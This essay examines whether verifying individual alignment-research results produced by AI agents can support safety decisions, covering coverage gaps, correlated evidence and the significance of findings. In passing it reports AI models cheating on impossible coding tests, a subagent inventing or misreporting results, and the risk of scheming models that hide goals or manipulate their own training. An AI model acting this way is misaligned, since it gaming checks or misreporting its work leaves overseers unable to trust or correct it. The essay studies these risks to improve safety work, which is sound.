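# Checking individual research results versus covering the questions that matter

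## What checking a result establishes, and what it leaves out

Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. It includes experiments on existing models, such as training a model to stop flattering its users, and theoretical work on systems that nobody has built yet. Until recently people did nearly all of it, but AI companies and safety researchers now plan to hand a growing share to AI research agents, which plan, run and write up experiments with little human help. In the usual version of the plan, people, or tools that work independently of the agents, check each result and use only what passes, so that nobody has to trust the agents.

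The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, gives the main reason for wanting to automate this research. AI labour may soon speed up the building of more powerful systems. If making those systems safe still depends on a small number of slow human researchers, those researchers will probably run out of time.

Checking, or verification, means establishing that a stated result is correct, for example by re-running code or repeating an experiment. Coverage is how far the questions researchers study, and the results they report, include the ones that matter for a decision. The plan provides for checking. Coverage depends on reporting and on the research agenda, which is the set of questions a group or field chooses to study and the resources it gives to each. A body of research can therefore consist entirely of correct results and still have poor coverage.

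### Why judging work looked easier than doing it

Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, gave this reason for hope in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022): "Evaluation is easier than generation." A spectator can tell who is winning a football match without being able to play, and a shopper can compare two phones without being able to build one. Most computer scientists also believe that, for many mathematical problems, checking a proposed answer takes far less work than finding one.

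Leike's closest evidence came from academic research. He estimated that a paper for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, takes more than 1,000 hours to write, while four reviews of it take about 12 hours in total. Reviewing committees still agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. But if a conference accepts a quarter of its submissions, two committees that picked papers at random would agree about 62% of the time, so the 77% is weaker evidence than it looks. Agreement also doesn't show that either committee was right.

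Leike named exceptions to the principle that evaluating work is easier than producing it. Writing your own signature is easier than judging whether a given squiggle is yours, and judging work may be much harder when its author is trying to hide a flaw. He thought the evidence strongly suggested that the principle holds for alignment research, but he did not claim to have shown it. He also wanted people to discard any AI output they could not rigorously evaluate.

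Nearly four years later, the claim looks sound for problems that come with a score and doubtful for many others. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike, now at Anthropic, reported measurable progress in several areas of alignment research, but little on what he calls hard fuzzy tasks, despite much of a year's effort. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, define fuzzy tasks as those without clear evaluation criteria, and argue that human judgement is systematically flawed on some of them. Leike counts automated alignment research among the hard fuzzy tasks. To get around the difficulty, he suggests letting models try many things, filtering the findings, and having the models replicate the most interesting ones many times. Replication would raise confidence in the findings that pass the filter, but someone would still have to decide which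 findings are interesting.

Producing research has also become very cheap. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) report that one of their agents cost roughly $4 an hour, while they paid human researchers $150 an hour. The agents produced far more methods than a person could inspect by re-running them. Even if judging one result takes less work than producing it, people may not have time to judge them all.

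### Four kinds of check

If someone runs the same program on the same data with the same settings and gets the same number, this shows that the program produces that number. It rules out invented figures and copying errors, but it doesn't show that the program does what its author claims. According to *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI research tools, AI-generated code may run successfully while implementing the wrong algorithm, and a re-run will reproduce that error exactly. Chen and colleagues added a separate check in which an AI model compares each method's written description with its code and rejects the method if the two differ in any important way.

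Leike's 2022 essay describes a harder case, in which a malicious system could plant a hidden weakness in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A reviewer who did not know this was possible would miss it.

Who does the checking also matters. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026) cites a randomized study by Brodeur and colleagues in which 103 teams assessed whether research was reproducible. Teams of people scored 94%, people with AI assistance scored 91%, and AI-led teams scored about 37%. Newer models may do better, but a laboratory that also hands the checking to agents should first measure how well they do it.

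A proof assistant is software that tests each step of a formal proof against the rules of logic. If the proof passes, the theorem follows from its stated definitions and assumptions, and nobody needs to trust the author. This is valuable because, as Bowkis and colleagues note, AI models have written compelling but false proofs. But the software cannot test whether the definitions capture what people care about. Suppose agents prove that a training method never produces a deceptive model, but their definition of deception covers only false statements. The theorem could be valid, and the method could still produce a model that misleads people by leaving things out.

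**Scoring on a benchmark.** A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule. A score certifies how well a model did on those items under that rule. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes a clear example. Nine Claude agents worked on weak-to-strong supervision, which means training a strong model with only a weaker model as its teacher. The problem stands in for people who supervise systems cleverer than themselves. The agents tried to raise a measure called performance gap recovered (PGR):

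PGR = (S − W) / (C − W)

Here S is the strong model's score after the weak model has taught it, W is the weak model's score, and C is the strong model's score after training on correct answers. A PGR of 0 means the strong model did no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak teaching worked as well as correct answers would have. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000. The result is impressive, but it covers only one kind of task (predicting which chat replies people prefer) and one pair of small models.

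A score is also weaker evidence when it is the best of many. Chen and colleagues set agents to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth). Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the overall score was a geometric mean, so one benchmark without improvement was enough to give a method a score of zero. This prevented a method from doing well through a narrow gain on a single test, but it did not remove luck. The winning method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, and because every score contained some noise, the highest was probably inflated more than most. Chen and colleagues say their figure is biased upwards for this reason.

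Repeating an experiment on new data shows whether a result holds beyond the data the researchers used to find it. Anthropic's team applied two of the agents' methods to mathematics and coding tasks, which the agents had not used in their search. The best method recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on coding. The other recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made the model worse at coding.

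In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) also tried one of the stronger methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. The gain was half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect that their set-up was at fault, since they tried only one simple way of drawing out the model's preferences. They also conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models the agents worked on.

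The methods in the study by Chen and colleagues transferred better. For all ten failures, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the gains held on models up to 4.7 times larger. Still, a successful repeat shows only that a result holds under the conditions tested. Chen and colleagues did not test, for example, whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

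### From scores to conceptual work

These checks suit some kinds of research much better than others. Carlsmith distinguishes three broad kinds of domain by how people evaluate work in them. In "number-go-up" domains, evaluators mainly ask whether a precise measure improved, such as how well a language model predicts text. In "normal science", where he includes biology, physics and mathematics, they ask whether an experiment was well conducted or whether a hypothesis fits the data. Those questions are less precise, but people keep correcting their answers through experiments and formal proof, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. In "conceptual research", people can only think and argue, because neither experiment nor proof can settle a question by the time they need an answer. His examples are philosophy, futurism and some political debate, where disagreements last much longer.

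Whether research counts as conceptual depends on the available tests, not on how deep the idea is. Although Einstein's theory of relativity was a great conceptual advance, Carlsmith does not count it as conceptual research because physicists could test it through its predictions and its mathematics. Work can also change category. Some early ideas about how models might deceive their trainers were pure theory until models became capable enough for experiments.

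Alignment research has examples of each kind. Lowering the rate at which a model cheats on its tests is number-go-up work. The finding that models became broadly misaligned after being trained on insecure code is normal science. Carlsmith counts work on threat models (accounts of how a system could cause harm), research agendas, and safety cases (arguments that a system is safe enough to use) as conceptual. The four checks work well for scores and experiments, but they help much less with the tasks that decide coverage, because those are mostly conceptual.

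Carlsmith is nevertheless fairly hopeful. He doubts that people need major untestable advances to build an AI that does alignment research as well as the best human experts. He also thinks agents could do a lot of testable work on how to evaluate research that is hard to judge. For instance, an experimenter could withhold recent findings in a specialised field from an AI's training, then see whether people from outside the field can reach those findings with the AI's help. He acknowledges that such tests are easier to build in physics than in philosophy, because physics has answers to compare against.

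Carlsmith disagrees with Bowkis and colleagues largely about how much conceptual work people will still have to do unaided. Carlsmith accepts that a safety case is partly conceptual, since someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. Bowkis and colleagues call that step an overall safety assessment, and they expect it to go wrong in ways that reviewers will not notice. They also consider steering a body of research, including judging whether it is broad enough, hard to supervise.

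### What none of the four checks certifies

Suppose a laboratory has to decide whether to deploy a new model. Its agents have delivered forty reassuring studies, and each has passed the checks that apply to it.

The laboratory does not yet know whether the agents asked the right questions. It plans to let the model work unattended for days on the laboratory's own servers, but all forty studies might examine short conversations. Every finding would be correct, and the laboratory would still have learned very little about the use it plans.

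Short tests are easier to run and check, so there is a realistic risk that research will neglect questions that need longer ones. Chen and colleagues gave each method about 30 minutes of training, which let the agents try hundreds of ideas, but they warn that harder failures may appear only during work that lasts for days. In the Anthropic experiment, people chose the problem, the data and the scoring method, and gave each agent a loose starting direction. Clark (2026), in his AI research newsletter *Import AI 454*, described setting the research direction as the only meaningful human role in the experiment.

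The checks also don't show whether the agents reported their negative results. The agents might have run sixty studies and written up only the forty that came out well. Re-running those forty would confirm all of them but would not reveal the other twenty, in which the model misled its testers. Researchers usually call such unreported results the "file drawer."

The list of questions may also be incomplete even if everyone chose sensibly and reported everything. The laboratory might have listed ten ways the model could go wrong and studied each thoroughly. If the model has an eleventh fault that nobody thought of, there is no study of it to re-run, and the ten correct studies would not reveal the omission.

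Chen and colleagues note that their agents have nothing to improve when a failure has no benchmark, either because it is new or because it was too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one. In one test, an agent retrained an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 in about 60 hours. The retrained model scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, against 72% for the version Anthropic released. Chen and colleagues caution that the finding covers those ten failures and does not directly apply to overall alignment.

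## How correct results can add up to a wrong conclusion

A company deciding whether to release a model has to draw on many results. Some describe how the model behaved in tests, some describe its internal workings, and others come from experiments on weaker models. An overall safety assessment combines them into one judgement.

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute define this assessment as an estimate of the probability that the next model is not scheming, which means covertly and strategically pursuing a hidden goal. The estimate has to show a low risk and be calibrated. About 99 in every 100 models that a calibrated assessor rates as 99% likely to be safe turn out to be safe.

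Assessments range from one person's opinion to a safety case, the most formal kind. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) note in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that the British nuclear industry has used safety cases since 1965, and that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both included them in their safety frameworks.

The argument that checking individual results is not enough has three premises:

1. A safety decision rests on a whole body of results.
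2. Each check concerns one result in that body.
3. Even if every result is correct, the body may leave out something important, or its results may depend on one another in ways that nobody has noticed.

If all three premises are true, a laboratory could check every result perfectly and still make the wrong decision. Few people would dispute the first. The second is mostly right, since a re-run, a formal proof, a benchmark score and a repeated experiment each apply to one result at a time. The third is easiest to see with numbers.

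### Twenty possible failures

Suppose a new model could fail in twenty dangerous ways, such as deceiving its users or sabotaging code. Each failure has a 5% chance of being present, independently of the others. Researchers study twelve of them and correctly find that all twelve are absent. Nobody has studied the other eight, and the chance that the model has at least one of them is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%.

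Checking the results more carefully hardly changes this. Suppose each study has a 1% chance of missing a failure that the model has. When a study finds nothing, the chance that the model has that failure falls from 5% to about 0.05%. Possible misses across all twelve studies add less than half a percentage point to the total risk. Studying a thirteenth failure and finding it absent lowers the total risk by about three and a half points.

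| Failures studied and found absent | Chance that a study overlooks a failure that is present | Chance that the model has at least one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 20% | 41% |
| 12 | 1% | 34.1% |
| 12 | 0% | 33.7% |
| 13 | 0% | 30.2% |
| 20 | 1% | 1.0% |

Improving checking matters much more when it starts out poor. Cutting the miss rate from 20% to 1% does about as much good as studying two more failures.

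The 34% figure assumes that the unstudied failures are as likely as the studied ones. If researchers studied the most likely failures first, and each of the remaining eight had a 1% chance of being present, the risk would be about 8%.

The figure also assumes that the failures are independent. They could instead all come from a single training flaw that one model in ten has. A model with the flaw would have a 50% chance of showing each failure, and a model without it would show none. Each failure would still have a 5% chance of being present overall, but twelve clean results would almost rule out the flaw, and the risk from the other eight failures would be about 0.003%.

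The same twelve correct studies are therefore consistent with a risk of one in three and with a risk of one in 37,000. To choose between those figures, the laboratory has to know how the failures are related, which it can't learn by repeating the studies.

Feakins and colleagues criticise AI developers for relying too heavily on this kind of evidence. In their view, current safety cases present a system as safe because the developer could not find problems with it at deployment. Aircraft engines are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, and testing is only one step among many. In the twenty-failure example, a design decision that halved the chance of every failure would cut the risk from 34% to 18%, because it would also affect the eight failures nobody studied. The laboratory would need a good reason to believe the decision had this effect, and that reason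 would be harder to check than a test result.

### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues set aside the possibility that agents deliberately sabotage research, and describe two ways people could still deploy a dangerous model by mistake.

In an output-level failure, individual results are wrong and reviewers don't notice. Current models already make plenty of errors. For example, Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. They say many errors are still fairly easy to catch but expect this to change as agents take on work that is harder to check.

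In an aggregation-level failure, every result is correct, within its stated uncertainty, but people make a mistake when they combine the results. Suppose an agent writes ten papers, and each gives evidence that the next model is not scheming. If the papers are independent evidence, together they suggest that the risk is low. But all ten might assume that the "persona selection model", an account of why AI assistants behave like humans, is the right way to understand the new model. If that assumption is wrong, all ten could be misleading for the same reason.

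Bowkis and colleagues give no figures for this, but an invented example shows how large the effect can be. Suppose an assessor initially puts the chance that the model is scheming at 20%. Each paper is certain to be reassuring if the model is not scheming, and has a one-in-three chance of being reassuring if it is. Ten independent reassuring papers would cut the assessor's estimate to about 1 in 240,000.

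Suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared assumption is false, and that if it is false, every paper comes out reassuring whatever the model is like. The risk after ten papers is then about 2.4%, or 1 in 41. Three papers are enough to bring the risk down to 3.2%, and a thousand would still leave it at 2.4%.

Engineers have tried to reduce this kind of dependence by resting a safety claim on two lines of argument. *The use of multilegged arguments to increase confidence in safety claims* (Littlewood and Wright, 2007) examines this approach for software-based systems. The informal reasoning is that two different versions of a component should be more reliable than either alone when only one has to work. In the example, splitting the ten papers into two sets of five that rest on different assumptions would lower the risk from 2.4% to about 0.3%, but only if the two assumptions are unlikely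 to fail together.

Bowkis and colleagues identify three sources of dependence. Agents may share weights, training data and training objectives. Human reviewers may share biases, and papers may share methods and concepts. Some dependence is easy to find, such as when two papers use the same technique for reading a model's internals. Other dependence is hard to find even for a careful reader, because several papers can be dependent as a group even when every pair of them is independent. Dependence can also appear suddenly. If a new model learned to manipulate its own training, all the papers that had assumed models couldn't do this would fail at once.

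They suggest borrowing tools from safety engineering, such as Bayesian belief networks, which map how pieces of evidence depend on one another. Such a map can include only the dependencies its makers know about.

A commenter on the summary that Bowkis and colleagues posted on the discussion site LessWrong compared the problem to the 2008 financial crisis. Analysts had priced bundles of loans using correlations from a period when house prices only rose. Each model was reasonable for that period, but the overall position was disastrous once prices fell.

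There is also direct evidence that AI systems tend to make the same mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine AI models judged the same 1,000 items. With independent errors, all nine should have been wrong together on fewer than one item, but they were all wrong on 51. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

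Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.39, the panel was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. By the same formula, even an unlimited number of judges with that correlation would be equivalent to only about 2.6.

In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten model judges provided about as much evidence as 3.5 independent ones, even when all ten agreed, and switching to a different family of models did not eliminate the shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that more accurate models make more similar mistakes, so better judges are not necessarily more independent. These experiments mostly concern short judging tasks, and they don't show how strongly findings in separate research papers depend on one another, but they make it unsafe to assume independence when copies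 of one model write the papers and other copies review them.

### Why errors in AI-generated research may be harder to spot

People also make errors that nobody notices. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why errors in AI-generated alignment research may be harder to spot than errors in human work:

- Training pushes agents towards work that human judges approve of. Where the judges have blind spots, the remaining errors will tend to fall inside them.
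- Agents may make mistakes that a human reviewer wouldn't think to look for. An agent might name a file "scheming_test.py", for instance, and so reveal the purpose of the test to the model taking it.
- Agents that share weights, training processes and data are likely to produce more correlated research than a group of different people.
- Agents can produce far more research than people can. A larger body of evidence can contain more complicated dependencies, and reviewers may feel pressure to work quickly.
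- A method for aligning a very advanced system may depend on arguments that no person can follow.

The experiments on AI judges support the claim about correlated work, but the claim about arguments that nobody can follow is a prediction about future systems. Bowkis and colleagues did not measure how often reviewers miss such errors, but they propose an experiment in which one team uses an agent to hide errors in a collection of papers and another team, with help from agents, tries to find them.

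A footnote in their paper lists tasks that are hard to supervise. The one most relevant to coverage is steering a body of research, which in the twenty-failure example includes noticing that eight of the failures have no studies.

At first, people would do that job. As automation advances, Bowkis and colleagues expect agents to propose research directions themselves, while people act more like a funding body evaluating the results of its grants. A funding body can read reports from the projects it paid for, but it may never hear of a project that nobody proposed.

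### Could cheap AI labour study everything?

If the problem is that nobody studied eight of the failures, a laboratory with thousands of agents could study those too. Carlsmith thinks automated researchers could build huge collections of tests, record how models behave in a very wide range of circumstances, and look for patterns that predict their behaviour elsewhere. In the example, studying all twenty failures with a 1% miss rate would leave a risk of only about 1%.

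That calculation assumes that the laboratory knows all twenty failures, and nobody can show that a list of dangers is complete. Some questions are also unsafe to test directly. As Bowkis and colleagues point out, researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm to see whether it does. They have to rely on substitutes, such as tests of honesty, and judge how much these reveal. Extra labour produces more results from the substitutes but doesn't settle how much those results reveal.

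Another LessWrong commenter thought the paper worried too much about overconfidence. The commenter argued that people will know some AI-generated research is poor and trust all of it less, so millions of AI papers might change their minds only as much as thousands of human papers would. This distrust would protect a laboratory from some mistakes, but it would also make AI research less useful. It would not help with failures that no paper has studied.

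### Can people check coverage itself?

People can also check parts of a claim that research covers the important questions. Engineers who test self-driving cars keep a map of the situations that matter, such as combinations of weather, road type and other drivers' behaviour, and record how thoroughly they have tested each one. *Coverage-driven alignment*, a post on the Foretellix CTO Blog, proposes doing the same for AI. Foretellix sells verification tools, so it has a commercial interest in the method.

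The post gives an illustrative map of situations that might tempt a model to misbehave. On this map, an AI chief executive tempted by profit has a failure rate of 0.5%, compared with 5.2% for an AI researcher tempted by reputation. But testers had run only 23% of the expected tests on the chief executive, against 95% on the researcher, so the lower rate is much weaker evidence. Someone reading the test results one at a time could easily miss this.

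Checking the map is the best reply to the second premise because it covers the whole body of results. In the twenty-failure example, a map with twenty entries would have eight empty ones. The weakness is that the chosen entries may be incomplete. If the map had only fifteen, researchers could fill every one and still face a 23% risk from the five missing failures.

The post acknowledges that nobody quite knows the right entries in advance, and it recommends revising the map as testing goes on. Testers also can't try every combination. In the post's example, a situation has six features, and ten possible values for each would give a million combinations. The method therefore starts with one or two features at a time and varies the others at random.

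The method is also weaker against a model that is trying to deceive its testers, because an average failure rate means little when an adversary can seek out the worst case. *When is misalignment just a bug*, another post on the blog, by one of the method's inventors, expresses much less confidence that the method will help with strategic deception than with ordinary faults. A LessWrong commenter who works in the same field added that coverage maps do not solve the problem of combining correlated evidence.

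### Human science has the same gap

No scientific field has ever had a complete list of questions, yet science has advanced. Nineteenth-century physicists widely accepted, without supporting evidence, that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's special theory of relativity in 1905 led physicists to abandon it. Bowkis and colleagues use this example to show that expert judgement can be badly wrong and that repeated testing often corrects it.

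Carlsmith is optimistic about alignment research for a similar reason. Researchers can experiment directly on AI models, change their internals, and get results as fast as computers can run the experiments, while biologists and physicists have to wait for slower physical processes.

But correcting an error takes time, and someone has to find it before it does too much damage. Eighteen years passed between the aether experiment and Einstein's theory, and a mistaken theory of light hurt nobody in the meantime. An overly optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous model before anyone found the mistake. Carlsmith similarly argues that researchers can usually repeat a training run if they make an error while trying to improve a model's abilities, but they might not get a second attempt after an error in a safety case.

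The strength of this objection therefore depends on whether developers can recover from a mistake. With current models they usually can, and Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that misalignment in those models is often easy to catch. The objection is much weaker for a system capable enough to stop people from correcting or withdrawing it.

Human fields also have outsiders, who can find problems that insiders miss. The LessWrong commenter who raised the 2008 crisis gave the example of aviation in the 1980s and 1990s, when autopilots met their specifications but some aircraft still flew into the ground. It took human-factors researchers, who study how people use machines, to show that pilots could misunderstand what the automation was doing. Agents that share weights and training data may provide fewer such outsiders than a human field does.

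### Could one decisive result be enough?

Bowkis and colleagues describe a range of possibilities, from a single experiment clearly proving or disproving that the next model is scheming to an assessor having to weigh all the evidence together. When an assessment needs fewer pieces of evidence, the dependencies between them are simpler, so a decisive result would remove most of the problem of combining them.

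A single result could more easily show that a model is unsafe than that it is safe. One clear demonstration that a model sabotages safety tests could be enough to stop its release. A claim of safety has to cover every serious way the model could fail, and it usually depends on several smaller claims that must all be true. If ten independent claims each deserve 95% confidence, the chance that all ten are true is only about 60%.

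*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) applied this kind of reasoning to part of a safety case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. It suggests that high confidence would be very hard to reach even for the individual claims, and harder for the argument as a whole. This result assumes that the claims are independent and must all hold, but several lines of argument for the same conclusion might justify more confidence.

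A laboratory could instead ask an agent to pick the few papers that matter most. Bowkis and colleagues reply that the laboratory would then have to trust the agent's choice.

They also suggest having an agent write a few new studies that capture the findings of a large collection of research. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the collection's conclusions, and the first agent's score would depend on how well the second one did. People would then have much less to check. But if the collection has no study of the other eight failures, the second agent could predict every conclusion correctly and the laboratory would still know nothing about those failures.

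## Why checking a result does not show that it matters

The significance of a truth is how much it matters, given what people want to do or understand. A study of short conversations can be correct but have little significance for a laboratory that plans to leave its model working alone for days.

### Why scientists look for more than truth

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001) that science aims at significant truths, because most truths are of no use or interest to anyone. *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science* (Brown, 2010) gives the example of the endless facts about how the things in Brown's office are arranged over time. Kitcher compares science with map-making. A subway map distorts distances and leaves out hills, which suits passengers, but a hiker needs to know where the hills are. No atlas could serve every purpose, so nobody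 can say how good a map is without knowing what people want it for.

Magnus (2008), in *Regarding scientific significance*, explains why it is hard to define significance without mentioning anyone's interests. If a truth is significant whenever it helps people discover further truths, then a fact that only helps someone catalogue trivia is significant. Requiring the further truths to be significant too would exclude that fact, but it doesn't explain what makes a truth significant. Counting the further truths doesn't help either, since most lines of inquiry could lead to infinitely many. Some philosophers still hold that knowledge of the world's structure is valuable in itself. Magnus cites Michael Bishop and J. D. Trout, who think this gives physicists a reason to look for the Higgs boson whatever its practical use, but he says they offer no argument for that view.

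According to Kitcher, some questions matter because their answers are useful in practice, and others because people are curious about them, as many children are about dinosaurs. Many scientific questions matter only because they help answer another question. Magnus gives the example of syphilis. Before scientists discovered the bacterium that causes it, researchers studied how cases varied with climate and season, since a pattern might point to the cause. After the discovery, that question stopped mattering, although the case counts were as accurate as before.

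Kitcher also describes how a community would ideally choose its questions. Its members would learn about one another's preferences and vote on a list of priorities. Experts would then list projects that could address those priorities, and the members would weigh the costs and ethical problems and vote on a research agenda. After the research, they would decide how to use the results. Kitcher doesn't expect anyone to hold these discussions. He calls science "well-ordered" if it divides its effort the way the members would have recommended.

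Keren (2013), in *Kitcher on Well-Ordered Science*, argues that there is no reason to adopt this ideal. Magnus thinks it could not produce a precise agenda for basic research, because so much depends on what people happen to be curious about. Brown calls curiosity a "weak peg" for the significance of science, and doubts that people would agree about what is interesting without further reasons. But Brown and Magnus both accept that significance depends on context or interests, and neither treats significance as part of truth.

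### The right answer to the wrong question

In *Criteria for Scientific Choice* (1963), the physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, took up the practical question of how a government should divide its money among fields when researchers in all of them want more.

Weinberg separated internal criteria from external ones. Internal criteria concern how well a field is doing by its own standards: whether it is ready for rapid progress, and whether its scientists are competent. External criteria concern its value to everyone else, including its usefulness for technology, its benefits to society and how much it helps neighbouring sciences. Weinberg gave the external criteria more weight, and he thought a field's own experts were poorly placed to apply them. He rated high-energy physics highly on internal criteria but much lower on external ones.

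Checks on individual results help mainly with one of the internal criteria, competence, and reveal little about the external ones.

Statisticians call competent work on the wrong problem an error of the third kind. Traditionally, an error of the first kind is a false alarm and an error of the second kind is a missed effect. In a 1948 paper on comparing several populations, Frederick Mosteller suggested a third kind, in which a researcher correctly rejects a hypothesis for the wrong reason. For instance, the researcher might rightly conclude that one population has higher values than the others but pick the wrong one.

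The better-known meaning of "error of the third kind" comes from Allyn Kimball's *Errors of the Third Kind in Statistical Consulting* (1957), which defines it as giving the right answer to the wrong problem. Kimball was concerned with statisticians who misunderstand what their clients need. Another statistician could repeat the calculation and get the same answer without discovering the error. To find it, someone would have to ask the client what the answer was for.

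### Can people check significance too?

Reviewers can check correctness by comparing a claim with something its author doesn't control, such as the rules of logic or new data, so two reviewers with opposite aims should reach the same verdict. Significance is harder to check because it also depends on the decision someone has to make, what people already know, and what the same effort could have achieved elsewhere, none of which a reviewer can learn from the result alone.

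The judgement is still partly factual. Once a laboratory decides it wants to know whether a model can safely work unattended for days, there is a right answer about whether a study of short conversations helps, but someone has to ask that question.

Experts probably agree about what is important in clear cases, but evidence from peer review suggests much less agreement about the rest. NeurIPS gave the same submissions to two committees in 2014 and again in 2021. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, report that a second run would have rejected about half of the accepted papers, and that half of the variation in review scores was subjective. These scores combine significance with other qualities, so the experiments don't show how much reviewers disagree about significance alone.

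People can also wait to see which results others cite or use. *A Science Funding System Beyond the Linear Model* (Douglas, 2026) argues that citations may mean something to scientists but don't measure value to society. Douglas also thinks nobody can know in advance which curiosity-driven projects are best, and proposes that funders choose among competent proposals by lottery. Even an excellent record of later use covers only the research that people did.

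The strongest objection is that some research has measurable practical value. Douglas calls research aimed at a stated practical goal "mission-directed", and funders can judge it by whether it reaches the goal. In one of her examples, the US Department of Defense stopped funding a line of ecological research on military bases because the work, though still scientifically interesting, no longer helped anyone manage the land. The department could check the work's significance because it had stated its purpose and could see whether the research served that purpose.

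These objections are weaker when a laboratory has to decide before the later evidence arrives. Citations come too late to inform a decision about releasing a model. Measured value helps with some results, since a laboratory can find out within days whether a new training method makes a model lie less often. It doesn't help much with an overall safety assessment, whose value depends on whether it correctly predicts the model's behaviour after release. For that, the laboratory has to rely mainly on expert judgement, but it could test that judgement by comparing what the same experts expected of earlier models with what those models did.

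### Two papers that their judges rejected

Kirgis and colleagues used expert judgement of this sort to test AI research agents. They gave an agent the main question from each of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked the papers' authors to review what it wrote. Because the papers weren't public, the agents could not look up the findings. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and extra computing power for experiments.

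One question was whether researchers can break down, measure and control a language model's "personas", or stable patterns of behaviour, as positions in a space of traits by changing the model's weights. The agent also had to test whether the traits were independent and whether they affected some behaviour it had not trained directly.

The other question concerned prior-fitted networks, which make predictions about tables of data from labelled examples. These models become less accurate, without any warning, when new data differ from the examples. The agent had to design an alarm that would go off when accuracy dropped but not when the data changed harmlessly. The alarm also had to depend on a feature specific to this type of model.

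The agents handled the engineering well. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People intervened three times, to fix a software bug, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. The literature reviews impressed the reviewers, who also thought the agents' early hypotheses resembled their own first ideas.

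They rejected both papers anyway. On a scale from 1 (strong reject) to 6 (strong accept), the personas paper scored 2 and the alarm paper scored 1. Both scored 2 out of 4 for significance.

| Criterion | Personas paper | Alarm paper |
|---|---|---|
| Quality (out of 4) | 2 | 1 |
| Clarity (out of 4) | 1 | 2 |
| Significance (out of 4) | 2 | 2 |
| Originality (out of 4) | 3 | 2 |
| Overall (out of 6) | 2 | 1 |

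David Africa, who reviewed the personas paper, thought the agent had hand-picked its five main traits without a good reason. The agent trained the model on text typical of each trait, then measured the trait mainly by counting words from a list associated with it, so the measurement may have been circular. Africa also couldn't see what problem the method solved. The agent's own results showed that changing the weights worked no better than a comparable method that adjusts a model's internal activity.

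The agent in the other experiment tried several warning signals from inside the network, found that they failed, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the reviewer, called that conclusion a "huge leap". He agreed from his own experience that the signals the agent had tried don't work. The finding about those signals was therefore probably correct, but it added little and did not support the general conclusion. Nguyen also thought the alarm the agent recommended instead was largely a copy of earlier methods.

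The log review makes these rejections especially relevant to checking. Kirgis and colleagues read the raw model calls and all the code the agents had saved, and found no sign that an agent had hidden or misrepresented experiments to make its conclusions more attractive. The team spent more than a hundred hours on the logs, according to its summary, AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*. Both agents began with more marketable claims and dropped them when the evidence contradicted them. Five times, a subagent (a helper started by the main agent) invented or misreported a result, and the main agent caught each error before the final draft.

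An auditor looking for concealed or invented results would probably have passed both papers. The papers failed because the agents chose their data poorly, drew conclusions that were too broad and found results of limited value. Some of these are ordinary methodological faults, so the experiment doesn't test significance alone.

The agents also had trouble judging which criticisms mattered. Their AI reviewers raised many of the points that the human reviewers later made, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents mostly responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to change the experiments.

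The experiment covered only two papers, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Reviewers may also have preferred their own approach. In a side comment, Africa wrote that the agent's paper "basically misses the point of our paper", which included creating a space that people could search when training future personas. Like Kimball's statistician, the agent was given a question that left out part of what the client wanted, in this case that purpose.

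Kirgis and colleagues repeated the alarm experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw many of the same failures, although this agent used real data that had shifted over time or place instead of relying almost entirely on artificial changes. The team acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself into runaway superintelligence, and it published the reviews so that readers could form their own view.

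### Right-looking results with wrong explanations

An agent can also reach a result that looks right but misunderstand why it holds. Eulig (2026) calls this "correct answer, wrong mechanism" in *Position*, a workshop paper for the machine-learning conference ICML. This error is closer to Mosteller's than to Kimball's. It affects how much a result matters because people use the explanation to decide where else the result applies.

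In 28 runs, Eulig gave agents a simulation of a light detector buried in ice and asked whether the arrival times of light could distinguish muons from electrons. He counted a run as a case of the problem when the result held up on the agent's own data, but the agent either defended it with physics that contradicted the data or extended a claim beyond the conditions that supported it.

| Instructions | Claude Opus 4.6 | Two Gemini 2.5 models |
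|---|---|---|
| Open question | 3 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
| Five-step research process | 0 of 5 | 2 of 2 |
| Correct measurement supplied | 0 of 5 | 0 of 2 |
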